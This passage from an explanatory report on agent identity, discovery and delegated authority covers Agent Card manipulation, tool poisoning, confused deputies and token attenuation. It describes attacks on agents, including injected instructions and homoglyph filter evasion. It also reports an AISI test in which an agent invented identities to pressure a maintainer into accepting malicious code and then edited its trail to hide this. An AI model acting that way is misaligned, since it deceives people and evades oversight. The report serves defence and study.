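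Cequence has a commercial interest in these findings, because it sells products that detect bots by their behaviour and advises websites to judge visitors by what they do in a session. The marketplace, the carrier and the agents are unnamed, so the figures are hard for outsiders to check, and no independent measurement appears to have confirmed them. The figures are good evidence that both kinds of disguise occur, but weak evidence of how common either is.

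### Synthetic voices and faces

If the householder gives her assistant spoken orders, the assistant can compare her voice with a stored sample. Copying a voice used to require a recording of it, but in 2024 Nan Jiang and colleagues presented Foice, an attack that needs only one photograph of the victim's face. Foice estimates the vocal features that tend to go with such a face and fills in the rest at random, so the attacker can generate several voices and try each one. All eight voice-authentication systems the researchers tested, including those of WeChat and Microsoft Azure, were vulnerable.

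That result is too old to show how often current products fail, because both speech synthesis and its detection have advanced since. But the attacks a voice check can withstand still depend on its design. Anyone with a recording of a fixed passphrase can replay it. Asking for a new phrase each time stops a simple recording, but not a synthesiser that can read out any text. A detector can look for traces of synthesis, but it may miss those of a synthesiser it was not trained on. Limiting attempts makes Foice harder to use because the attack benefits from repeated guesses, but someone with a good recording of the victim may need only one try.

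For actions such as opening a front door, an assistant is safer treating a voice command as a request and asking the householder to confirm it on her phone. An impostor then needs her unlocked phone as well as an imitation of her voice. The same applies to a face on a video call.

This only works if she enrols the phone beforehand, as another case from *Agents of Chaos* shows. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. He offered photographic proof, but both agents refused him, and Doug objected that the researcher controlled the methods of verification he was offering. They then asked for confirmation from the owner's Discord account, which was one of the accounts the researcher had called stolen. They were right to refuse him, but a thief in control of the Discord account would have given them the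 same answer as the owner did. An owner who had really lost the account would also have had no way to regain control.

### People who don't exist

An invented person has no original to compare him with. He can have a valid email address, a regular account and even his own signing key, and he will pass every check of whether he controls them. The false claim is that another independent human being is involved. One invented person can lend support to a proposal, and large numbers of them raise the separate problem of fake crowds.

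In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether seven AI models could solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project to complete its task. It researched the project's maintainers, who were real people, then created several false identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

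The maintainer refused the code. AISI's first alert came from traffic leaving through the anonymity network Tor, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately made the test permissive by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the filters AI companies use to block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt wrongly implied that the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI hadn't told them not to. The institute can't yet say when the agent's behaviour reflected an understanding that its targets were real.

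The behaviour was also rare. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained line of activity, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These numbers can't be used to predict how often a public product would behave this way, because public versions keep their filters. But the runs do show that a current model can invent people to win someone's trust without being told to.

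The agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents on the same challenge found the instructions and used the accounts. Several agents can therefore pose as the same invented person in turn. In a system that ties conduct to accounts, a record of good behaviour under that person's name may be weak evidence of how the agent now using it behaves.

The maintainer didn't need to know who was behind the accounts, because he could review the code and reject it however many people seemed to want it. Similarly, when the householder's assistant receives a glowing reference for a repair firm, it can ask the dishwasher's manufacturer whether the firm is on its approved list.

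### Must an agent say that it is one?

The agent on the telecoms carrier's site had apparently come to do what its users wanted, and it misrepresented only what kind of visitor it was. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity raises the question of whether that is acceptable.

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products were not welcome, and Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon also alleges that Perplexity disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser (Engadget, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, 2026).

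Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit appeals court soon put that order on hold, and cancelled it on 4 August. As National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* (2026) explains, the user's own browser communicates with Amazon and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon directly. The judges therefore concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with Perplexity's help.

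Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026) points out that the court limited its decision to the record before it. The facts would be different for an agent that contacted Amazon from its maker's own servers. The court also settled who was accessing the site but did not decide whether an agent has to disclose that it is one.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon meanwhile amended its suit in the district court. In the latest ruling, the judge cut some of the amended claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

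Amazon argued in its petition that the August ruling weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which agents enter secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the petition. It was concerned that the ruling leaves unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

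Perplexity compares its assistant to an ordinary browser that goes where the user directs it (Bloomberg Law, *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows*, 2026). It also accuses Amazon of trying to protect its own AI tools and keep showing customers ads (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU, both civil liberties groups, urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the computer-access laws.

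Both sides have a point. The string Amazon wanted would have let it identify visiting agents, which is useful to a shop investigating fraud or a disputed order, but it would also have let Amazon turn away a competitor's customers. If a rule required agents to declare themselves, honest operators would therefore lose access to some sites, while dishonest ones could still pose as desktop browsers.

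A signed declaration would stop credential thieves from posing as a known agent, but the site could still refuse the genuine agent. Operators would have more reason to declare their agents if doing so didn't let every site block them. One possible compromise is to require a signed declaration only where an impostor could do real damage, such as at sign-in, payment or a change to an account, and to let agents read public pages without one.

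## How agents advertise themselves and mislead those who choose

An agent that truthfully declares who operates it can still exaggerate what it can do. When the householder's assistant looks for someone to mend the dishwasher, it compares firms by reading their Agent Cards, which the firms write themselves.

### From the card to the choice

Version 1.0 of A2A defines 14 fields for a card, eight of them compulsory. Most hold technical settings, such as the agent's address and the formats it accepts. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues identify four that contain free text for a language model to read: the agent's name, description, provider and skills. Each skill has its own name and description, and may include sample requests. A repair firm might list "dishwasher repair" with the sample "My dishwasher won't drain". Ghumare calls these samples "closer to product copy than to documentation", because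 an orchestrator reads the skills when deciding whether to send the firm work.

The assistant's software copies this free text into the model's input, next to the householder's request. At this step, a stranger's words cross the trust boundary. The model then picks a card, and the software sends the job to the address on it. A2A has no shared vocabulary of skills that ordinary software could compare, so, as Ghumare notes, developers must either leave the matching to a model or write their own routing table.

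Honest cards can also mislead. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) points out that descriptions may omit relevant abilities or overlap so much that the orchestrator sends the task to the wrong agent. If one firm offers "appliance service" and another "kitchen repairs", the assistant can't tell which one fixes dishwashers. Firms therefore have a legitimate reason to describe themselves fully, which makes it harder to distinguish description from manipulation.

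A signature proves who published a card. If an attacker breaks into the firm's website and swaps the card without getting the firm's key, an assistant that requires a signature from that key can detect the swap. But the firm can also sign a claim such as "we fix 99% of dishwashers on the first visit", and the signature will be valid whether or not the claim is true.

### Three groups of manipulation

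Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sort ten ways of manipulating a card into three groups, according to what the attacker wants to achieve.

The first group influences which agent the orchestrator selects. The attacker does not change how well their agent works, but uses its card to steer the orchestrator towards that agent with commands, unsupported boasts or messages to the software that screens cards. A repair firm might write in its card that assistants should recommend the firm first for any kitchen appliance.

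The second group misrepresents capabilities. A company that only sells spare parts might list dishwasher repair as a skill. A subtler version splits the harmful ability between two skills that each look harmless. For example, one skill reads a customer's calendar to find a time for the visit, and another emails visit summaries to partners. Together they can reveal to an outsider when the house will be empty.

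The third group evades checks. An attacker might write an instruction using letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones, so that a filter searching for the usual spelling misses it but the model can still interpret it. Hiding the instruction in pages of harmless text can have a similar effect.

### What the public cards contained

To see how common such cards are, two people separately labelled the 310 valid cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had found by probing 36.1 million domains from a March 2026 web crawl. They agreed on 300 and disagreed only on whether the other ten were benign or suspicious. After discussing those ten, they classed 282 cards as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious.

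The malicious card belonged to Einstein, an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies. Its description included the claim that Einstein "should be the top recommendation" for anyone who wanted such a tool. A reader could easily take this for advertising, because it appeared among ordinary marketing claims and was not phrased as a command.

The annotators judged only the wording of the cards and did not test the agents, so some of the 282 cards labeled benign may belong to agents that can't do what they advertise. One malicious card is also too few to estimate how common such cards will be once more orchestrators choose agents this way and a top ranking is worth more.

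### How well software catches a manipulated card

The team also built SECCARD, which screens cards before an orchestrator reads them. It first discards files that lack a compulsory field. Fixed rules then check for signs such as invisible characters, superlatives and skills that don't fit the description. Separately, a language-model judge labels the card benign, suspicious or malicious. The judge has no tools or memory, so a deceptive card can at most distort its verdict. Using both checks helps with cards like the Einstein card, which the rules rated only suspicious but language-model judges labelled malicious.

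Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tried nine models as the judge. For one test they took 60 benign real cards and made ten altered copies of each, one for each kind of manipulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards (its recall) and wrongly flagged one of the 60 harmless cards, a false-positive rate of 1.7%. A second such mistake would have doubled that rate.

For another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 260 manipulated cards from scratch. The judges' recall on these cards ranged from 25.8% to 92.3%, although they all had the same instructions. The table compares five of the nine judges.

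| Judge | Untrusted real cards caught (of 28) | Benign real cards wrongly flagged (of 282) | Altered cards caught (of 600) | Invented cards caught (of 260) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 25.8% |

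Mistral Nemo caught nearly all the untrusted (suspicious or malicious) real cards but missed most of the altered and invented ones. Stricter scoring explains part of this gap, because a judge had to label the worst altered and invented cards malicious, not just suspicious, to get credit. But Mistral Nemo also missed most of the milder altered and invented cards, where either label counted. A judge that does well on today's public cards may therefore do badly against deliberate attacks.

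Several good judges had trouble catching boasts and hints like the Einstein example. GPT-5.5 caught 86% of the invented cards of this type, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 57% and GPT-5.4-mini caught 31%.

Real attackers would probably be harder for the judges to catch than these tests suggest. The manipulated cards came from the same list of ten techniques that guided SECCARD's design, and nobody revised a card after a judge had caught it. A fraudster could keep rewriting his card and trying it on a public model until it passed. The tests also don't show how many of the manipulated cards would have persuaded an orchestrator to give the agent the job.

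### Why most warnings could be false

On the real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 untrusted cards and wrongly flagged about 14 of the 282 benign ones, so about 64% of its flags were right. This share depends on how common untrusted cards are, and here they made up 9% of the total.

Suppose instead that 1 card in 100 is untrusted. Out of 10,000 cards, 100 are untrusted and 9,900 are benign. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it catches about 89 of the untrusted cards and wrongly flags about 491 of the benign ones. Only 89 of its 580 flags, or about 15%, are correct, because there are so many benign cards that a 5% error rate among them produces more flags than there are untrusted cards.

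In the same example, a clean result is more useful. Only about 11 of the 9,420 cards that pass are untrusted, so the chance that a card is untrusted falls from 1 in 100 before the check to roughly 1 in 900 after it passes.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite would raise fewer false alarms. It wrongly flagged two of the 282 benign cards, and at that rate about 54% of its flags in the example would be right. However, that estimate is based on only two false alarms, and the model missed almost a third of the altered cards.

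A false alarm harms the flagged firm more than the householder. She loses little if her assistant skips an honest repair firm and hires another, but the skipped firm loses a customer. If thousands of assistants use the same judge, the firm loses nearly all its customers without learning why. It is fairer to check a flagged firm further than to reject it outright.

### How wording sways the choice

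In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (October 2026), Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues tested how far wording alone changes which agent a model picks. They copied the card of an agent that books flights, changed the wording, and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose an agent for 106 ticket-booking tasks.

When one copy of an agent had a name three times as long with the same meaning, the models chose the one with the shorter name 96.7% of the time. Longer descriptions had the opposite effect. When the researchers pasted one agent's description three times in a row, the models chose that agent for an average of 89.6% of the tasks. They gave the rest to an orchestrator agent that was also on the list, and none to the agent with the single description.

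The next two trials varied the tone of the descriptions. The models chose a positive description over a negative one about 98% of the time. When the two descriptions were similar in tone, the models still chose the more positive one 84% of the time on average.

The effect of repeating a description is the most worrying result, because repetition gives the model no new information about the agent. The behavior behind the 98% figure is easier to justify, since a negative description may contain good reasons to avoid an agent. The exact percentages may not hold for current systems, because both models were old by October 2026, all the tasks were of one kind, and the paper reports no control for the order in which the cards appeared.

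*Advertising to Agents* (2026), a study of how agents choose between tools such as weather services, supports the general finding. In its exploratory part, all five models favoured sales copy over a neutral description. The study also found that checkable claims carried no more weight than empty praise. Praise next to a numerical limit drew agents towards tools that could not do the job. Similarly, an assistant might hire a repair firm whose card calls it "world-class" and then gives a travel limit that falls short of the householder's street. A warning in the agent's instructions changed the behaviour of only one of the five models.

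Once an orchestrator accepts a false claim, later agents often fail to correct the mistake. *Agent-Canary-Mas* tested misleading capability claims under A2A with three models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra. The attacks achieved their immediate aim, such as getting an unsuitable provider selected, in 97% to 100% of the completed tests. Of those successes, 81% to 83% also changed the outcome of the task. In the rest, later agents contained the damage, for example by asking for more evidence.

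### Hidden instructions in tool descriptions

In tool poisoning, a term from the security company Invariant Labs, an attacker hides instructions in the description of a tool that an agent reaches through MCP. *MCPTox* (2025) explains that the attack can work even if the poisoned tool never runs, because the tool's description has already influenced the model's reasoning. The description could make the model prefer that tool or change what the model sends to another one.

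This works the same way as a manipulated Agent Card, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues expect eight of their ten techniques to transfer directly. The damage can be greater under MCP, because some tools run with privileges on the user's own computer. A server can also update its list of tools during a session, so a harmless description may become harmful after somebody has checked it.

False credentials are easy to add as well. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a malicious document scanner that copies a genuine tool's description and provider name. Standard MCP gave the user's software no way to verify the name. The paper proposes authenticated tool definitions, which would expose the false provider. They would not show whether a correctly identified tool described as "secure" is in fact secure.

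### Four remedies compared

A **curated registry** is a directory of agents that lists only those its operator has vetted. The A2A Project's *agent discovery* page describes both company catalogues and public marketplaces, but A2A defines no standard interface for them, and the assistant's maker has to decide which to trust. A listing is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Zou and colleagues cite an attack called ClawHavoc that involved more than 800 malicious skills (add-on packages for agents).

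A registry can also change what the orchestrator reads. *Advertising to Agents* recommends putting capabilities and limits in structured fields, keeping sales text away from the model that chooses, and listing the entries in random order. If the repair firm's service area were a number in a field, ordinary software could rule the firm out before the model read any sales text. A firm could still enter a false number, and one with an unusual service might find no field that fits it. But this remedy is more promising than a warning in the prompt because it doesn't rely on the model to resist persuasion.

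Under InterSAGE, the distributor of a skill or the provider of a tool, not the agent itself, signs each claim about what the agent can do. The signed credential is tied to the agent's identifier, so another agent can't present it as its own. The orchestrator checks who issued the credential, whether it is still current and whether the skill fits the agent's permissions. Zou and colleagues conclude that an agent then cannot advertise skills it does not hold.

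That conclusion is too strong if "skill" means being good at the work. A distributor can truthfully certify that an agent has the distributor's repair-planning software without knowing whether the agent uses it well. The assistant would learn more from the dishwasher manufacturer's approval if the manufacturer had examined the firm's repairs. New firms would have no such approval at first, however good they were.

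**Trial tasks.** An orchestrator can test an agent's ability directly before hiring it. For example, it can send a translation agent a paragraph for which it already has a reliable translation. Such tests are easy to run for digital work, but the householder has no spare dishwasher on which to test the robot. A dishonest agent may also do well in the trial and badly afterwards, especially if it can recognise a test.

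*Agent-Canary-Mas* tests a guard that compares an agent's claims with the available evidence and can require a fresh check. In finance tasks under A2A, the guard cut the success rate of false capability claims from 93.5% to 46.8%. Among the false claims that succeeded, the share that changed the outcome fell from 80.9% to 20.9%. The task completion rate fell only slightly, from 98.0% to 96.7%, but under another protocol, BCS, it fell from 100% to 76.7%. These percentages are rough, because A2A had 65 pairs of finance tasks for five classes of risk, and some of the printed figures are more precise than a single run of so few pairs could produce.

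**Human approval.** The householder may notice that a firm is a hundred miles away or that its price is absurd, but she can't object to text she doesn't see. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, describes instructions in tool descriptions that human reviewers can't see but that still reach the model. Ghumare explains that A2A lets an agent pause a task until it gets a credential or a person's approval, but the agent requesting approval also writes the explanation of why it's needed.

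Approval is therefore more useful if the assistant builds the request from facts that the firm did not write. The request could show the householder the domain the assistant has verified, whether the manufacturer lists the firm, and the exact hour for which the door would open. Asking her about every card would defeat the purpose of having an assistant, so the best time to ask is just before the assistant sends her address or lets anyone in.

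## How authority passes from a person to a chain of agents

Once the assistant has chosen a repair firm, the robot needs to get through the front door. The householder could give the assistant her smart-lock password, which it could pass to the firm's agent, which could load it into the robot. Each of them could then do anything she can do with the lock, including opening the door at night or adding new users. The lock's log would show only her name. To stop the robot, she would have to change the password, which would also cut off her assistant.

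A limited token avoids most of these problems. It can permit one opening on one morning, and it can name the householder, whose authority it carries, and the robot that uses it. The householder can cancel it without changing her own login.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, a service can't distinguish the agent from its principal. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token records whom it represents. Adding limits to a token, such as a ten-minute expiry, doesn't by itself turn impersonation into delegation, because the token can still hide who is using it.

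### Exchanging one token for another

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, also known as RFC 8693, is the IETF standard for trading one token for another. An authorization server, which in this example belongs to the lock's maker, issues the tokens. The repair firm's agent gets its own token in four steps:

1. The firm's agent obtains a token that represents the householder, called the subject token. An entry named "may_act" can state that this agent is allowed to act for her.
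2. The agent sends the server the subject token together with an actor token, which represents the agent itself. It also states where it wants to use the new token (the front-door lock) and which permissions it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether its policy allows the exchange. It should also authenticate whoever is asking, because otherwise a thief with one stolen token could trade it for others.
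4. The server issues a new token. The householder is still its subject, and an entry named "act", short for actor, identifies the firm's agent.

If the robot then exchanges this token for its own, the server puts the robot in the "act" entry and nests the firm's agent inside it. The nested entries record who held the authority, with the earliest holder deepest. The lock may use only the subject, the other top-level entries and the current actor to decide whether to open. Jones and colleagues specify that earlier actors are listed only for information, so under the standard the lock can't refuse the robot on the grounds that an earlier agent is untrusted.

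The history also omits what each earlier agent was allowed to do, so the lock can't check on its own whether the authority shrank at each step. The standard leaves that to the server's policy. In the RFC's example of delegation, the new token is derived from the user's token but expires 59 minutes later than it.

Careless requests can also give an agent more access than it needs. If an agent lists two permissions and two services in one request, it is asking for both permissions at both services. An agent that wants to open the front door and read the garage's log should make two separate requests, or it may also receive the right to open the garage.

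Companies can still record the chain in incompatible ways. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing specifications don't define one consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token, or to classify what kind of entity an actor is. His proposal would fill that gap, but it is an individual Internet-Draft that expires on 1 November 2026, not a standard.

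### Authority that can only shrink

Attenuation supplies the rule that token exchange leaves open. Let G be the set of requests that the householder's original grant allows, and let R₁, R₂ and so on be the sets that the later restrictions allow. The authority of the agent at step n is

Aₙ = G ∩ R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

where ∩ means keeping only what both sets contain. A request has to satisfy the original grant and every restriction since. If the grant and the restrictions expire at times t₀, t₁, …, tₙ, the authority ends at min(t₀, t₁, …, tₙ), the earliest of them.

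Suppose the firm has moved Tuesday's repair to the morning. The authority over the door then shrinks as follows.

| Who passes it on | Limits they set | Authority that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Householder to assistant | Front door, 08:00 to 18:00 | Front door, 08:00 to 18:00 |
| Assistant to the firm's agent | One opening, 10:00 to 12:00 | Front door, once, 10:00 to 12:00 |
| Firm's agent to robot | Robot 7 only, 09:00 to 11:00 | Front door, once, 10:00 to 11:00, robot 7 only |

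The firm's agent wrote 09:00, but it gained nothing by doing so, because the assistant's limit already excluded the hour before ten.

The formula doesn't fully cover limits that get used up. If the firm's agent is allowed one opening and gives two robots a token for one opening each, both tokens satisfy every restriction, yet the door can open twice. The lock has to count openings against the original grant, not separately for each token. Similarly, an agent with a $200 budget could pass the full limit to three others, which could spend $600 between them unless the payment service keeps a shared total.

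### Macaroons

A macaroon is a token whose holder can add limits but can't remove them. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed it for cloud services in *Macaroons*. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code for a new message without the key, or work out the key from a code.

The lock starts with a secret root key K and a random number N. Each code then serves as the key for the next one:

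s₀ = HMAC(K, N)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "front door, 08:00 to 18:00")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "one opening, 10:00 to 12:00")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "robot 7, 09:00 to 11:00")

The assistant receives N, the first limit and s₁. It adds its own limit, computes s₂ and sends N, both limits and s₂ to the firm's agent, but not s₁. The firm's agent does the same for the robot, which receives N, the text of all three limits and s₃.

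If the robot deleted the words "robot 7", it would need a new final code to match the altered text, which it can't compute without s₂. It can only add another limit, using s₃ as the key. The lock recomputes the whole chain from K and N, compares the last code with s₃, and checks that every limit holds. Both time limits apply, so the door opens only between ten and eleven.

The assistant and the firm's agent could narrow the token without contacting the lock or its maker. In a token exchange, they would have had to contact the server each time. But each of them still has the broader token it started from, so attenuation limits only the agent that receives authority.

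Like an ordinary access token, a macaroon works for anyone who copies it, so limiting it to "robot 7" is useful only if the lock can recognise robot 7. For example, the limit can include the robot's public key, and the lock can challenge the robot to sign a nonce.

Birgisson and colleagues regard third-party caveats as their main innovation. They call a limit a caveat, and a third-party caveat requires fresh evidence from another service. The assistant could add one that requires the householder's approval through a service on her phone. The robot would then have to fetch a short-lived proof of approval, itself a macaroon, and present it with the original. The robot's software ties the two together before sending them, so a fraudster who tricks the robot into sending him the proof can't use it with a macaroon of his own.

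Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires the root key, and anyone who has that key can forge any macaroon based on it. The repair firm would therefore not learn that a token was fake until the robot reached the door. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that macaroons improve on older public-key systems only in efficiency and ease of adoption. Madden (2024) describes how to add such limits to OAuth tokens (if a token has several expiry times, the earliest applies), but he lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use macaroons.

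### InterSAGE's signed chain

InterSAGE applies a similar rule to the maximum permissions on an agent's signed card. The developer declares these permissions, and the operator can only select from them. An agent can also create a child agent with its own card. Before the registry issues the child's card, software checks that the child's permissions are a subset of the parent's and that the chain of agents isn't too long. The child's card can't outlast the parent's.

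Anyone with the registry's public key can verify these cards, so the repair firm could check one before dispatching a robot. However, every new child needs the registry, whereas the holder of a macaroon can narrow it alone.

The chain also works better within a single company than it does for the repair. A child inherits its parent's customer account, and Zou and colleagues describe delegation from one account to another as "structurally impossible". The assistant and the firm's agent would have to open a session instead, and a session allows at most what both agents' cards already permit. The card of the firm's agent would therefore need to include the right to open this door before the two agents made contact. A general right to open customers' doors would meet that condition, but it is far more than one repair requires. The design needs a way for one agent to lend a specific permission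 to an agent on another account.

### The confused deputy

Even a correctly narrowed token can serve the wrong person. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics. Users could also choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user chose the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

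The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's, and no way to keep them apart. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. To get debugging output, a user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and this user had none for the billing file.

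The repair firm's agent is in much the same position, because it holds door tokens for dozens of customers. If it picks a token based on a message's contents, one customer's message could lead it to open another customer's door. Hardy's remedy works well against this, because ordinary software can attach to each job only the token that came with it, so the model never chooses among them.

The remedy works less well within a single job. Suppose the householder's assistant still has its token for Tuesday and receives a message about the repair that includes a line asking it to open the door at 10:30 for a courier with a spare part. If the assistant complies, the lock receives a request with a genuine token, for the right door, at a permitted time. Every check passes, because none covers why the assistant made the request. The calendar invitation aimed at Gemini exploited the same gap, and a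 message from a peer agent can too.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk give what they describe as the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016). They relate it to information-flow integrity, which broadly means that untrusted input can't influence protected actions. This condition is hard for an agent to meet, because much of an agent's usefulness comes from acting on outside text. For example, a genuine message that the robot is running late should lead the assistant to move the booking.

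InterSAGE doesn't solve this problem either. Zou and colleagues say the protocol doesn't cover prompt injection that misuses an agent's authorised permissions. Their chain can guarantee that a deceived agent stays within its limits, but not that it uses its authority on its principal's behalf.

The practical response is to limit what a deceived agent can misuse. The assistant can give up its all-day token as soon as it has passed the narrow one to the firm. Fixed software can also fill in the robot, the door and the hour from the booking the householder approved. The model could then send a request to open the door, but text in a message couldn't change those details.

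### Expiry and revocation

Suppose a thief copies a door token with 60 minutes left, and the lock works offline, so it checks only the token and the clock. The thief can use the token for up to 60 minutes, even if the householder notices the theft after two. If tokens last five minutes, he has at most five. If theft is equally likely at any moment in a token's life, shortening that life from 60 minutes to five cuts the thief's average time from 30 minutes to two and a half.

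A token that lasts five minutes instead of an hour must be renewed twelve times as often. For 10,000 agents working around the clock, that means 2.88 million renewals a day, compared with 240,000 for one-hour tokens. If the server that issues the tokens fails, all the agents lose access within five minutes rather than within an hour. Short-lived tokens also don't stop a thief who has stolen whatever the agent uses to renew them.

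The lock could instead check each token with the server before opening. Revocation then takes effect almost at once, but the robot can't get in if the network fails. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, wants every agent's action to trace back to a person "who can withdraw authority at any time". An offline lock can't fully meet that requirement because it keeps accepting a revoked token until the token expires.

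Delegation can make the delay longer. Jones and colleagues note that an exchange doesn't closely link the old token to the new one, so cancelling the old token doesn't automatically cancel the new one. A new token can also expire later than the old one. Suppose the assistant's token expires at 11:00 and every new token lasts an hour. If the firm's agent exchanges it at 10:59, the new token lasts until 11:59. The robot exchanges that one at 11:58 and can open the door until 12:58, almost two hours after the assistant's authority ended. If the server applied the earliest-expiry rule, all three tokens would expire at 11:00.

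To revoke authority early, a system has to find every token that came from the original. An OAuth server can do this if it records each exchange and cancels all the related tokens together. InterSAGE records parents and children, and cancelling a parent's card cancels all its descendants. A verifier that relies on a stored copy of a card still has to be notified of the change. With macaroons, the lock can discard the root key it created for Tuesday's visit once it receives the instruction to do so. Every token in the chain then fails, including any the householder never knew about, because the lock can no longer recompute their codes.

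Cancelling tokens doesn't stop work that is already under way. The firm's agent may have hired a parts supplier's agent and given it the householder's address. Each agent therefore has to stop its own work and pass the cancellation on to any agent it gave work to, though this can't force the supplier's agent to delete the address.

### Access for one purpose, used for another

A confused deputy is an honest program that somebody else misuses, whereas in intent deception the agent requesting access misrepresents its purpose. A repair robot could enter at 10:15 with a valid token, mend the dishwasher and film every room for a burglar. The lock would let the robot in because its one request to the lock was legitimate.

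Wang and colleagues describe a case from Hao and colleagues in which a malicious robot joins a team as a cooperative member and secretly observes how the others move. A neural network trained on sequences uses these observations to predict where the team will be congested. The robot then plans routes that save its own resources while it avoids detection. The others reveal their routes and habits to it by working alongside it. Wang and colleagues' summary gives no success rate, so the case is better evidence of how such an attack works than of how often it would succeed.

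The attack shows why it is hard to limit a token to a particular purpose. A token can permit a robot to share a warehouse floor with its teammates, but the robot must observe them to avoid collisions, and the abuse begins with the same data.

Restricting what each member learns can help even when nobody knows which member is dishonest. *HoLA Robots* (2023) studies a related attack, in which a robot leaves its assigned plan to reach a forbidden zone while trying to stay undetected. The defence makes robots observe one another, so a deviating robot can't easily lie about its position. The central planner also announces only a short stretch of the plan at a time, so the attacker has a harder time finding a safe moment to leave. The paper proves that this prevents attacks by a class of robots that won't risk detection. Robots that accept the risk can still try, but in experiments the defence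 caught them significantly more often. The overhead was small enough for teams of tens to hundreds of robots.

The assistant can apply the same principle to the repair. It can give the firm a postcode for the quotation and the full address on the morning of the visit, without disclosing when the householder will be away during the rest of the week.

Wang and colleagues also recommend continuous authentication, which means monitoring an agent's behaviour throughout a task and authenticating it again when that behaviour changes. In their example, a foreign agent starts with ordinary data queries to a government agent and gradually moves on to classified matters. Gradual change is harder to notice than sudden change, and an agent that shifts slowly enough may never trigger an alarm. A stricter monitor would interrupt more honest agents whose tasks have changed.

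### Task limits, payment mandates and asking the principal

The most direct protection is to tie permissions to a task and withdraw them when it ends. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that monitors the environment and needs only harmless sensor data. If its operator reassigns it to confidential mapping, the system should verify the agent's identity again and change its permissions. For the dishwasher, the task might include reading the model number, booking a visit and opening the door once.

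Somebody has to translate the task into permissions, and the permissions will never match the task perfectly. If the assistant isn't allowed to order a spare part, the repair stops until the householder extends its authority. If she allows "anything needed for the repair", the limit depends on the model's judgement, which injected text can influence. Task limits are therefore most dependable where software can check them exactly, such as limits on which door the assistant can open, when it can open it, or how much it can spend.

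A payment mandate is a statement, signed with the principal's key, of what an agent may buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Zou and colleagues see as complementary to InterSAGE, introduced such mandates in September 2025. In AP2's first version, users could sign the exact basket and price if they were present, or sign conditions in advance if they would be absent. In the second case, the agent could buy once an offer met the conditions.

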